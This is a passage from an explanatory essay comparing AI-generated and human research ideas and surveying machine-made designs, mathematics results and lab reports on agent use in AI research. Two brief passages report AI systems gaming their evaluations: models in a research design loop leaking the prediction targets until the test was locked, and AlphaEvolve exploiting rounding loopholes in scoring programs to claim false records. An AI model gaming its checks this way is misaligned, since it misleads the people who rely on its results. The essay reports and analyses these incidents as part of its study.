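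The researchers could change details of the experiments, such as the test data, but not the proposed method. They made about three changes per idea on both sides. Reviewers found the two groups of projects about equally faithful to the original proposals and gave the code the same average score. Differences in how well people carried out the ideas are therefore unlikely to explain the results:

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
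|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Novelty scores fell by 1.05 points for the AI ideas and 0.01 for the human ideas. Overall scores fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and 0.63 for the human ideas. The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures, but the human ideas' final lead was not significant on any of them when each idea counted once. With only 43 projects, the study shows that the AI ideas' initial advantage disappeared, but it gives weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

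Luck may account for part of the 1.88 points that the AI ideas lost on effectiveness. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out started with an average effectiveness score of 6.00, while the AI ideas in the 2024 study averaged about 5.5. A group that starts with unusually high scores tends to get lower ones from new reviewers, which could explain perhaps half a point of the loss.

Most of the fall seems to have come from reviewers seeing the results. People who reviewed the proposals had often assumed that the experiments would work. Those who reviewed the finished projects saw, for instance, that an elaborate AI-designed method for making a model more empathetic did barely better than a basic prompt for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Six of the AI proposals had included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers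 replaced these with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six proposals did not change the conclusions.

The drop in novelty scores is harder to explain, because testing an idea doesn't change how new it is. Stricter reviewing can't be the whole explanation, since the human ideas kept their novelty scores. Perhaps the machine's proposals described familiar techniques in unfamiliar words, and reviewers recognized the techniques once they saw working code. Moon's team similarly found that AI answers to short creative tasks could score high for creativity without containing new ideas.

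Both studies tested a single model from June 2024, now several generations old, on one inexpensive kind of research. Si and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to projects that need complex modeling or large-scale training, the projects that matter most for building a better AI system.

### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

Carrying out a proposal by hand takes 100 hours, so few studies can do it. IdeaTaste, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues published in November 2026, instead compares agents' proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish. It covers more than 90,000 proposals and 11,566 papers from January to August 2026 in machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models, which are programs that predict how an environment will change.

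The benchmark scores reading and ideas separately. For reading, it divides the number of works that two documents both cite by the number that at least one of them cites. If each cites 20 works and they share 8, the overlap is 8/32, or 25 percent. The program pairs each document with its closest counterpart in the other group. Human papers scored about 19 percent when compared with one another. The agents' proposals scored about 5 percent when compared with the human papers, which is 26 percent of the human level.

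To compare ideas, a language model summarizes each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A search program finds the five proposals most similar to each human paper, and another model judges whether any of them agrees with the paper under each heading. Agreement counts for more under headings where it is rare. Each heading's weight is −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that agree under it with another human paper. Among papers on machine learning systems, 28 percent shared their problem with another paper, for a weight of 1.8, and only 4 percent shared their approach, for a weight of 4.6. Matching an approach therefore counts about two and a half times as much as matching a problem.

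Human papers averaged about 12 percent on this measure when compared with one another, and the agents scored about 2 percent, or 18 percent of the human level. A perfect score was not realistic, because even researchers in the same field seldom have the same idea in the same year.

The human level also has some built-in advantages. A human paper could be matched with any of more than a thousand other papers, but with only 300 proposals from each group of agents. Zhong and colleagues therefore had two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers, up to 17 times the original number, and the scores rose only a little. People writing in 2026 could also read one another's new work, while the agents could cite nothing after 2025, and the researchers could not correct for this difference.

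AI ideas also trail human papers on a coarser measure, but by less. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared AI ideas with human papers that built on the same earlier work. The AI ideas covered 28.5 percent of the keywords at the frontier of their field the following year, and the human papers covered 36.5 percent. The agents therefore reached 78 percent of the human level, compared with 18 percent on the finer measure.

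The two results are compatible if agents pick the right subjects but do something different with them. In automated research, Zhong and colleagues labeled every document with its tasks and methods. One group of agents, which could read proposals from an earlier round, covered about 95 percent of the tasks in the human papers and 91 percent of the methods, counting common ones more heavily, but only half of the task-method combinations.

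### Whether an unmatched idea is a bad one

A benchmark like this penalizes a machine for any idea that no person would have had. This is a serious objection, because such ideas would best show machines surpassing people. Zhong and colleagues accept that a low matching score does not by itself mean low quality.

One of their examples shows how a sensible proposal can fail to match. Some language models consist of many parts called experts, only a few of which run at a time. A device with little memory has to keep fetching experts from slow storage. A method in one 2026 paper reduced the delay by training the model to reuse the experts it had just used, and an AI proposal contained nearly the same idea. Another proposal by the same AI model was to predict from the user's prompt which experts to fetch in advance, without changing the experts themselves. The benchmark counted this as a miss,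 though it could work just as well.

Their answer to the objection is the blind review, in which 11 reviewers rated 192 documents. Half were AI proposals and half were human papers, and half of each group had a match on the other side. Every document received two reviews, with scores converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Human papers | AI proposals with a match | AI proposals without a match |
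|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 66.2 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 54.2 | 46.6 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 39.2 | 37.9 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions, not missed opportunities. The table only partly supports this. The overall ratings of matched and unmatched proposals differ by 1.3 points, which is very little for groups of 48 proposals each. The differences are larger for feasibility and expected success, but reviewers had to guess these, and the Stanford experiment showed how wrong such guesses can be. Experts may also expect less of an approach just because it is unfamiliar.

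The comparison with human papers is also flawed because reviewers read the abstracts, and a published paper's abstract often reports that the method worked, while a proposal can only predict that it will. Reviewers also labeled the proposals as AI-generated 86 percent of the time, so hiding the sources had little effect. The review makes it unlikely that most of the unmatched proposals are excellent, but a few could still be very good.

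In automated research, proposals by the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash overlapped with earlier literature by 4 to 6 percent, so they were not just repeating old work. The human papers overlapped by 10 percent, but this doesn't prove that the machine was more original, because research groups often publish sequels to their own papers, which raises the human figure.

The choice of models is the result's main limitation. The six were Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon. Stronger models were available, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which had appeared in the web design benchmark a month earlier.

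We can't predict how those would score from the trend, because the two oldest models matched more human ideas than the four newer ones, even though the newer ones might have seen some of the 2026 papers in training. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and got the worst reviews, with an overall rating of 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had one of the lowest matching scores and the best reviews of any model, at 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Reviewers rated its proposals above the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution. These ratings are rough, with only 16 proposals per model, but they give no sign that models that match people more closely have better ideas.

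### Connecting ideas or replacing a part

Machines and people also differ in the kinds of ideas they have. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (July 2026), Chen, Zhao and Cohan started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to its idea. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked them to propose a new idea. Another model sorted all the ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 150 papers.

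The most common motivation for the models' ideas was the need to connect separate lines of work. It accounted for 47 to 64 percent of their ideas, depending on the model, and 12 percent of the human ones. The models' methods also combined or unified existing approaches more often, in 23 to 39 percent of cases compared with 5 percent for people.

Chen and colleagues measured the spread of ideas by entropy, scaled to equal 1 if all seven kinds are equally common and 0 if every idea is of the same kind. For motivations, people scored 0.93 and the models scored between 0.55 and 0.76. The gap was smaller for methods, where people scored 0.92 and the models scored between 0.72 and 0.88. Letting a model reason at length before answering made its ideas less varied. The share of ideas that proposed connections rose from 50 to 71 percent for one small model and from 52 to 59 percent for a larger one.

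In a closer analysis of two of the models, the researchers reduced each idea to one sentence. The main verb was "integrate" in 34 percent of the models' ideas and 2 percent of the human ones. People were about ten times as likely as the models to replace a component of an existing method, or to separate two things that earlier work had treated together. In Boden's terms, the models relied heavily on combinational creativity. Replacing a component or dropping an assumption is closer to changing the rules, though most such changes are too small to count as transformational.

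Some of this difference may come from the task. Anyone asked to find gaps across a handful of papers will be tempted to connect them, and the human authors were never given that task. Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other wordings of the prompt, but every version began with a set of papers. They also extracted each human idea by asking how it departed from earlier work, which may have made replacements stand out.

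Individual ideas can be good even when their range is narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly better than the human papers at identifying an obstacle precisely and avoiding generic phrases, but it too favored connections. A laboratory that got all its ideas from such a model might have many reasonable projects and still miss whole kinds of improvement.

### First drafts and tested ideas

IdeaTaste and the July study both compare a machine's first draft with an idea that people had already tested and revised. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) points out that a published idea is rarely the one a project started with. One project it describes aimed to turn tables into sentences using only a few hundred training examples. In early tests, a model could easily learn to copy facts from the table but not to write fluently. The researchers therefore kept the copying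 part and replaced the rest with a model that could already write fluently.

Li and Chen also compared 26 tested ideas with untested rewrites. A judge that read only the text preferred the rewrite in 10 pairs, and searching the literature did not prevent such mistakes. A fairer comparison would let machines learn from experiments too.

Si and colleagues did this in January 2026 by putting research ideas into a design loop. A model proposed 50 or 80 ideas at a time, a program turned them into code and ran the experiments, and the results went into the next round. After up to ten rounds, they compared the best result on each of two tasks with the best by people:

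| | Starting method | Best machine result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of a small model for mathematics (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training a small language model to a set standard (time) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics came from the best student in a Stanford graduate course, who was assigned the same task. The machine's winning idea was to drop two parts of the standard training formula and tune the settings carefully. On the speed task, the human record was more than nine times as fast as the machine's best. That record came from a public leaderboard where people had been competing since 2024. So the machine slightly outdid the best student in a class but was far behind a community of specialists. Good's chain requires the machine to match that community.

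More rounds would not necessarily have closed the gap. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding improvements, but the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, mostly stopped finding them early. During development, models repeatedly found ways to let the system being trained see the text it was supposed to predict, until the researchers locked that part of the test.

Si and colleagues then trained a model to have better ideas, using the experimental results as its reward. Its average idea improved but its best idea did not, because it settled on a few simple changes that were easy to implement. A laboratory needs only one excellent idea to build a better system, so a higher average helps little if the best idea stays the same.

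## Notable designs and discoveries made by machines

A design loop keeps only its best results, so a machine whose ideas are usually mediocre can still occasionally produce an outstanding design. Machines have been doing this for at least thirty years. Notable designs and discoveries accumulated much faster in 2025 and 2026, when AI systems improved parts of the chips and software they run on and solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

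### A circuit, an antenna and a Go move

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary program to design a circuit on a chip that software can rewire. Thompson chose the task, distinguishing a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The program loaded each candidate onto the real chip, played both tones and scored how clearly the output voltage differed between them. After a few thousand generations, the best circuit separated the tones almost perfectly. It used fewer than 40 of the 100 available cells and had no clock, the component engineers would normally use to time a signal.

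Some of those cells had no visible connection to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson disabled them. The circuit seems to have relied on physical quirks of that piece of silicon, because its performance also dropped when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. An engineer would have struggled to do the job with so few parts, but would have produced something that worked on any chip. The circuit broke the rule that digital parts should behave digitally, but Thompson had deliberately left that rule out of the program, so he deserves at least part of the credit for dropping it.

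NASA used an evolutionary program to design an antenna for its Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in March 2006. The antenna had to cover a wide range of directions. Engineers set the requirements, the program bent virtual wires into thousands of shapes, and a simulator scored them. Hornby, Globus and colleagues (2006), in *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms*, report that a pair of the resulting antennas was 93 percent efficient, compared with 38 percent for a pair of conventional ones from a contractor. The contractor's design may not have been the best that people could do. When the planned orbit changed, the team evolved a new antenna in about a month. The antenna looks like a bent paper clip, but it is an ordinary wire antenna in a shape nobody had tried, so the program was exploring within known rules.

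In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone one line further from the edge than players thought wise at that stage. It estimated that a person would choose that move about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated about equally improbable.

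The move was legal in Go and broke only a convention about good play. Such conventions matter, though, and players have since changed theirs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the professionals played better and made new moves more often.

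### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs the design loop on computer code. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator that can score any variant of it. Google's Gemini language models propose edits, the evaluator runs each edited program, and the system stores the promising ones and includes some of them in later prompts. In principle it can work on any program that a computer can score, and Google gave it several that Gemini itself depends on. Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe four of these jobs:

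- For Google's data centers, it wrote a short rule for assigning work to machines. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle.
- For Gemini's training, it found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces. This made that operation 23 percent faster and cut the total training time by 1 percent.
- For a coming version of Google's AI chip, the TPU, it removed unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimized heavily.
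- For graphics chips, it sped up a low-level program for attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words of a text to one another, by up to 32.5 percent.

Engineers set the goal in each case, and the evaluator measured time, idle capacity or circuit size. Tuning a program like the one for matrix multiplication takes specialists months, and AlphaEvolve did it in days. The chip circuit is the least impressive item, because standard software used later in the design process found the same saving independently. All four changes look like exploration, because they made existing methods faster without replacing them.

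The training result is a small, real example of a machine helping to build its successor. It also shows how quickly a bottleneck appears. An operation that runs 23 percent faster takes about 19 percent less time, so if total training time fell by 1 percent, that operation must have accounted for only about 5 percent of it. Even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. If AlphaEvolve instead found another 1 percent saving in every generation of Gemini, halving the training time would take about 69 generations. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each turn of this loop takes months.

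AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about three-quarters of them and improved it on about a fifth. Its most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The previous best general method, which follows from Volker Strassen's work of 1969, needed 49. Matrix multiplication makes up most of a language model's computation. About a month after AlphaEvolve's result, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published a version with 48 multiplications that did not need complex numbers.

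Later that year, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried the system on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. The system again matched the best known answer in most cases and beat it in several. It was also very good at finding loopholes in the scoring programs. If a program tolerated small rounding errors, for instance, the system could exploit them to produce a false record, so the mathematicians had to write stricter checks.

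In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025), Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to search for mathematical objects that would show how hard certain problems are to solve even approximately. Checking a single candidate could take an impractically long time, so they also had AlphaEvolve speed up the checking program, in some cases by a factor of 10,000. AlphaEvolve thus improved its own search process. The researchers then confirmed the final objects with the original slow check, so correctness still depended on a fixed human standard.

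### Chips from OpenAI and AMD

The other prominent case of machines improving the machines they run on came from OpenAI. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published on November 18, 2026, covers Jalapeño, the company's own chip for running language models, and work with AMD, which competes with Nvidia in graphics chips for AI.

In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that its Jalapeño chip went from design to production in nine months, with help from the company's AI models. According to *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), the models began to work on the circuits early in 2025 and redesigned adders, multipliers and the stages through which data passes. One redesigned multiplier is about 15 percent smaller and finishes in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder is also about 15 percent smaller and as fast as before. OpenAI estimates that the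 models' changes shrank the logic in the chip's vector unit by about 13 percent and in its matrix unit by about 10 percent. Tests on the finished chip confirmed the improvements.

The models rewrote the code that describes circuits in AMD's flagship graphics chip. Engineers had already optimized these circuits heavily, but the rewritten versions improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14 percent. AMD has put some of them into designs recently sent for manufacture and plans to use others in later versions. It also tested the models' changes to important blocks of its next flagship general-purpose processor and found single-digit percentage gains.

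Machines improved on the work of expert chip designers, at least in some blocks, and the result was good enough to manufacture. That would satisfy Koza's demand that a machine's result compete with human work. The size of the advantage is harder to judge. The 14 percent figure is the best result, not the average, and shrinking a block doesn't shrink the whole chip by the same proportion. OpenAI says the work took less than five months and that such progress normally takes about a year, which would make it at least 2.4 times as fast. But the usual pace is an estimate, because nobody gave AMD engineers the same blocks and another five months.

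People also chose the blocks and specified what each one must compute. The models could make an adder faster but could not change what it computes, so this is exploration too. Another project in OpenAI's publication, designing a processor core from a written specification, is closer to what Good had in mind because the machine starts without a human design to improve.

A model could help design the chip that trains or runs a later model. AMD says that joint design work with OpenAI shaped its MI400 generation of chips and now extends to the MI500. Under an October 2025 agreement, OpenAI is to run AMD chips that draw six gigawatts of power, with the first phase starting in the second half of 2026. The loop from one model to the next is slow because a chip takes many months to design and manufacture, and people carry the work from each stage to the next.

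The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman does not think such results come close to Good's chain. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he compares them with attempts to create life from ordinary chemicals. Chemists have made many parts of a cell, but they cannot get them to sustain one another, and a reaction that works alone may fail when another compound is present. He argues that improving components under human direction is likewise very different from a system that keeps improving by itself.

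The distinction is right, but the analogy makes the remaining step look harder than it may be. Nobody knows how to assemble a living cell, but engineers routinely combine new chips, training programs and models into working systems. Machines would have to take over a job that people already know how to do.

### Matrix multiplication

None of these improvements came close to answering the underlying theoretical question of how the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n becomes very large. The method taught in school takes about n³ operations. The smallest ω (omega) for which some method takes about n^ω operations is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It can't be below 2, because the product has n² entries to write down. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

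| Method | Exponent | Operations for n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| AlphaEvolve's 4 × 4 method, applied repeatedly | 2.79 | 150 billion |
| Best human result, 2024 | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |

In early October 2026, OpenAI published a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that the method came from an unnamed internal model and applied to complex numbers. On November 24 the company added a proof that no method can do better, whatever kind of numbers the matrices contain. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the 111-page result overturns the long-standing conjecture that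 multiplying matrices takes almost as few steps as writing them down. Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, has confirmed part of the proof.

People had worked steadily on this goal since setting it in 1969. Between 1990 and 2024, the best researchers in the field lowered the exponent from 2.3755 to 2.3713. OpenAI's model lowered it by a further 0.12, almost thirty times as much.

There is also unusually good evidence that the method was new. Most human progress since 1990 came from refining the analysis of a single construction by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd. In 2015, *Fast Matrix Multiplication: Limitations of the Coppersmith-Winograd Method*, by Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall, proved that a wide class of variants of this approach could never get below 2.3078. The model's method reaches 2.25, so it must lie outside that class rather than refine the usual technique further.

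Specialists quickly understood the method. Rafael Pass soon published an independent proof, according to Faisal, and on October 27 Shpilka (2026) explained the method to colleagues in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. This suggests that the argument contains ideas people can follow and reuse, and is not just an enormous calculation.

The result may do little to improve AI. An exponent describes how the amount of computation grows for very large matrices, and it leaves out constant factors, which can be huge. The methods behind the human record of 2.371 would save time only on matrices too large for any computer, so nobody uses them. A 23 percent gain in one low-level program may do more for the next language model than a theorem that settled a question open for 57 years.

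### Linear programming and the Hirsch conjecture

On the same day in November, OpenAI released solutions to two problems that the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the big open problems of her field. Both concern linear programming, which is finding the best plan under limits that can be written as straight-line inequalities. For example, a bakery might want the most profitable mix of bread and cake, given its flour, oven time and staff. The possible plans form a many-sided shape called a polyhedron, with one dimension for each quantity to choose. If a problem like the bakery's has a best plan, at least one best plan lies at a corner.

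The simplex method, which dates from 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner as long as the profit improves. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that the shortest path between two corners never has more edges than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 43 dimensions in 2010, but it exceeded the limit only slightly. This left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that the distance never exceeds some fixed power of the number of faces and dimensions. OpenAI's disproof shows that no fixed power is enough, and Lean has checked the proof. Gil Kalai, who proved a much weaker limit on the distance with Daniel Kleitman in 1992, discussed the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (2026).

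The other result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which OpenAI's model found. The number of arithmetic steps it needs depends only on how many quantities and limits the problem has. People have had efficient methods since 1979, but the number of steps those need can also grow with the number of digits in the data. In 1998, the mathematician Stephen Smale included the question of whether a strongly polynomial algorithm exists in his list of problems for the twenty-first century.

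If corners can be extremely far apart, a method that only moves along edges will sometimes need an enormous number of steps, so the new algorithm can't be a plain simplex method, however well it chooses its path. Allamigeon and colleagues had shown in 2018 that the most common version of the main alternative, which moves through the interior of the polyhedron, isn't strongly polynomial either. The new algorithm may well combine parts of both methods, but it had to depart from the standard form of each. People posed the question and defined what would count as an answer, but they could not have found the algorithm by adjusting the two textbook methods.

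### The Riemann hypothesis and the meaning of a proof

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. According to Klainerman, the work used as many as 10,000 agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, describes where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in mathematics.

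Human mathematicians had worked on both problems for generations without solving them, so the machines surpassed the whole community on those questions, not just its average member. People set the goal and the rules of proof.

Klainerman, who works on the equations of general relativity, wrote his essay in October, before the November results. He accepted that many of OpenAI's proofs were correct but denied that they show an ability to invent concepts. A proof may settle a conjecture through a new idea, a powerful extension of known methods, or calculations previously out of reach, and he thinks these should count differently. His example is the general equation of fifth degree, which Niels Henrik Abel proved cannot be solved by a formula using only arithmetic and roots. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely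 forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's idea became fundamental to algebra.

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, takes nearly the opposite view. He told a congress in July that AI would soon propose insightful definitions and conjectures as well as proofs. The matrix result fits neither view perfectly. It took more than calculation, because it required a method outside the class that specialists had been refining, but a new method for one problem is not a theory like Galois's.

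### Elliptic curves and proteins

Two other results from the same autumn are more modest. The first concerns elliptic curves, which have equations such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1. Drawing lines through points with whole-number or fractional coordinates on such a curve can produce more points of the same kind. A curve's rank is the largest number of independent starting points that each produce infinitely many others. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and mathematicians compete to find curves of high rank.

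*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (*Quanta Magazine*, 2026) reports that searches with AI raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026. People had needed 18 years to get from 28 to 29. A computer can check the points that establish a record, and nobody had found these curves before, so they are H-creative in Boden's sense. The exploration was superhuman, but it used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 and searched a space he had already opened.

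The second result comes from biology, where laboratory tests evaluate the designs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how the company's general-purpose models used reasoning and code to design proteins meant to attach to five chosen targets. Specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 percent of the designs attached to their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026).

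That rate is respectable but not a record. RFdiffusion, a specialized model whose results appeared in 2023, succeeded with about 19 percent of its designs, but its targets were different, so the two rates can't be compared reliably. In practice, 11 percent is often enough. If designs succeed independently at that rate, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that works. A working design is a protein that binds to its target, which is an early step toward a drug but doesn't show whether the drug would be safe or effective.

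The models had produced hundreds of candidate mathematical proofs, which people and other programs could check without experiments. But in biology, most designs that looked good on a computer failed in laboratory tests, and every failure took up lab time.

### Whether any of them changed the rules

Franceschelli and Musolesi argued in April 2026 that agents cannot yet reach transformational creativity, so the autumn results are a natural test of their claim. They distinguish three ways to go beyond known examples. If the known examples are dots on a sheet of paper, interpolation adds a dot between them, extrapolation adds one further out on the sheet, and hyperpolation adds one above the sheet, in a dimension that none of the examples had. They argue that only hyperpolation can alter the basic assumptions of a field.

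GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics by simplifying a series of expressions, finding a pattern and proposing a general rule. The two researchers classed this impressive discovery as extrapolation. For transformational creativity, they would want something like a new programming paradigm, an unprecedented artistic style or a new kind of geometry.

Their claim still holds by that standard, because nothing in the published results resembles the invention of a new geometry. Everyone who worked on matrix multiplication before October was already looking for a lower exponent, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis answers a question in the same terms Riemann used to ask it. Overturning two conjectures changed what experts believe without changing the concepts they think with.

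The reasons they gave for the claim have held up less well. They argued that imitating human text keeps a model within human thought, and that even an agent that builds its own tools only fills a gap in a space that people have already laid out. Yet most of the human literature on matrix multiplication followed a family of methods that provably cannot get below an exponent of 2.3078, and the model found a way to go lower. Perhaps it combined ideas from distant parts of mathematics, which would be combinational creativity of a very high order. Or perhaps training with rewards for correct proofs pushed the model away from what people wrote, an exception they had allowed for. Either way, training on human text restricted the model less than they had supposed.

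Their distinction between kinds of reasoning is also hard to apply. They say that language models can deduce theorems from established premises but cannot formulate original premises. But any finished proof is a deduction, even one that uses a revolutionary concept, as Galois's proofs did. We therefore can't tell from a proof's form whether the thinking behind it was routine.

A better test might be whether other people later use the machine's ideas for problems it was never given. That takes time. Joseph Liouville published Galois's main papers in 1846, 14 years after Galois died, and their importance became clear only in the following decades. In December 2026, it is too early to conclude that the methods published in October and November have transformed nothing.

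Klainerman raises a more fundamental difficulty when he asks what score could have guided a machine to calculus or the theory of evolution. No one has a formula for how good a concept is. One could score a new definition by how much it shortens the proofs of known theorems. Galois's symmetries might score well on that measure, but it would miss any concept that is mainly useful for theorems nobody has thought of yet.

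### Missing failures

Laboratories choose which results to announce. Klainerman reports that OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts on October 6, across many fields of mathematics. A list of 300 successes would look the same whether the company's models had attempted 400 problems, for a success rate of 75 percent, or 10,000, for a rate of 3 percent. AlphaEvolve's 67 problems are more informative because the mathematicians also described cases in which the system did no better than people or fell short.

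One correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis is enough to show that AI can help do something people had not managed in 167 years, however many attempts failed. Good's chain depends much more on how often attempts succeed and how much they cost. If every improvement to an AI system needed 10,000 agents and millions of dollars, as the Navier–Stokes solution did, a laboratory could afford only a limited number and would have to choose well.

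The successes listed here are also mostly in fields where a computer can recognize a good answer. A simulator scored the antenna, the rules of Go decided AlphaGo's games, and a proof checker can verify a proof that no one yet understands. Even Thompson's circuit was evolved to maximize a voltage. The list contains no celebrated building, novel or chair. Machines may be worse at designing these, or the reason may only be that nobody can score large numbers of them quickly.

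## What AI laboratories report about machines doing AI research

Good's chain depends more on the ordinary work of an AI laboratory than on machines' best results, such as a finished chip or a famous proof. In that ordinary work, people try many changes to find the few that improve the next model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published figures on how much of this work their agents do. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, examine its internal data.

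### Six phases of AI research

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides the work of a leading laboratory into six phases. It took the idea from O\*NET, a long-established catalog of the tasks that make up different jobs. The right-hand column follows one imaginary project, an attempt to make the next model use less memory:

| Phase | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Give the memory problem a team and some chips |
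| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Propose compressing the older parts of a conversation |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write the compression code |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Train small models with and without compression |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployed systems, outside work | Find out whether compression costs accuracy |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Explain the result to the team planning the next model |

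Most of the creative work is in deciding and designing, although analysis can be creative too, for example when someone notices that an odd result points to a better idea. A laboratory could have machines do all the building and running and still depend on people for every new idea.

OpenAI used this scheme to sort the output of its coding agents in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on September 6, 2026. It measured output in tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

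Tokens are a poor measure of planning. "Train the larger model" is four words but may take thousands of lines of code to carry out, so planning would be a small part of anybody's output. But OpenAI also states that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up. Agents have therefore moved furthest into building and running. The figures don't show how well agents would plan if OpenAI let them, though their proposals received low ratings in IdeaTaste, which is a reason for OpenAI not to let them.

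Agents have also replaced some of the help that researchers used to get from one another. Fewer people now post questions in one of OpenAI's main internal support channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where they ask them instead. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

### What 3.1 workdays measure

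By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the human total. The figure counts running time, which eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates as 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, including the subagents that other agents start. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that running time doesn't measure discoveries or successful experiments. An agent that spends three hours on a bug that a person would have spotted in ten minutes adds three hours to the total.

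Spending has grown even faster. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which OpenAI published on November 18, reports a median of $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users used as much as $23,000 a day. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), a study of OpenAI's usage data, found that the median researcher there generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, though this does not mean that researchers made 50 times as many discoveries.

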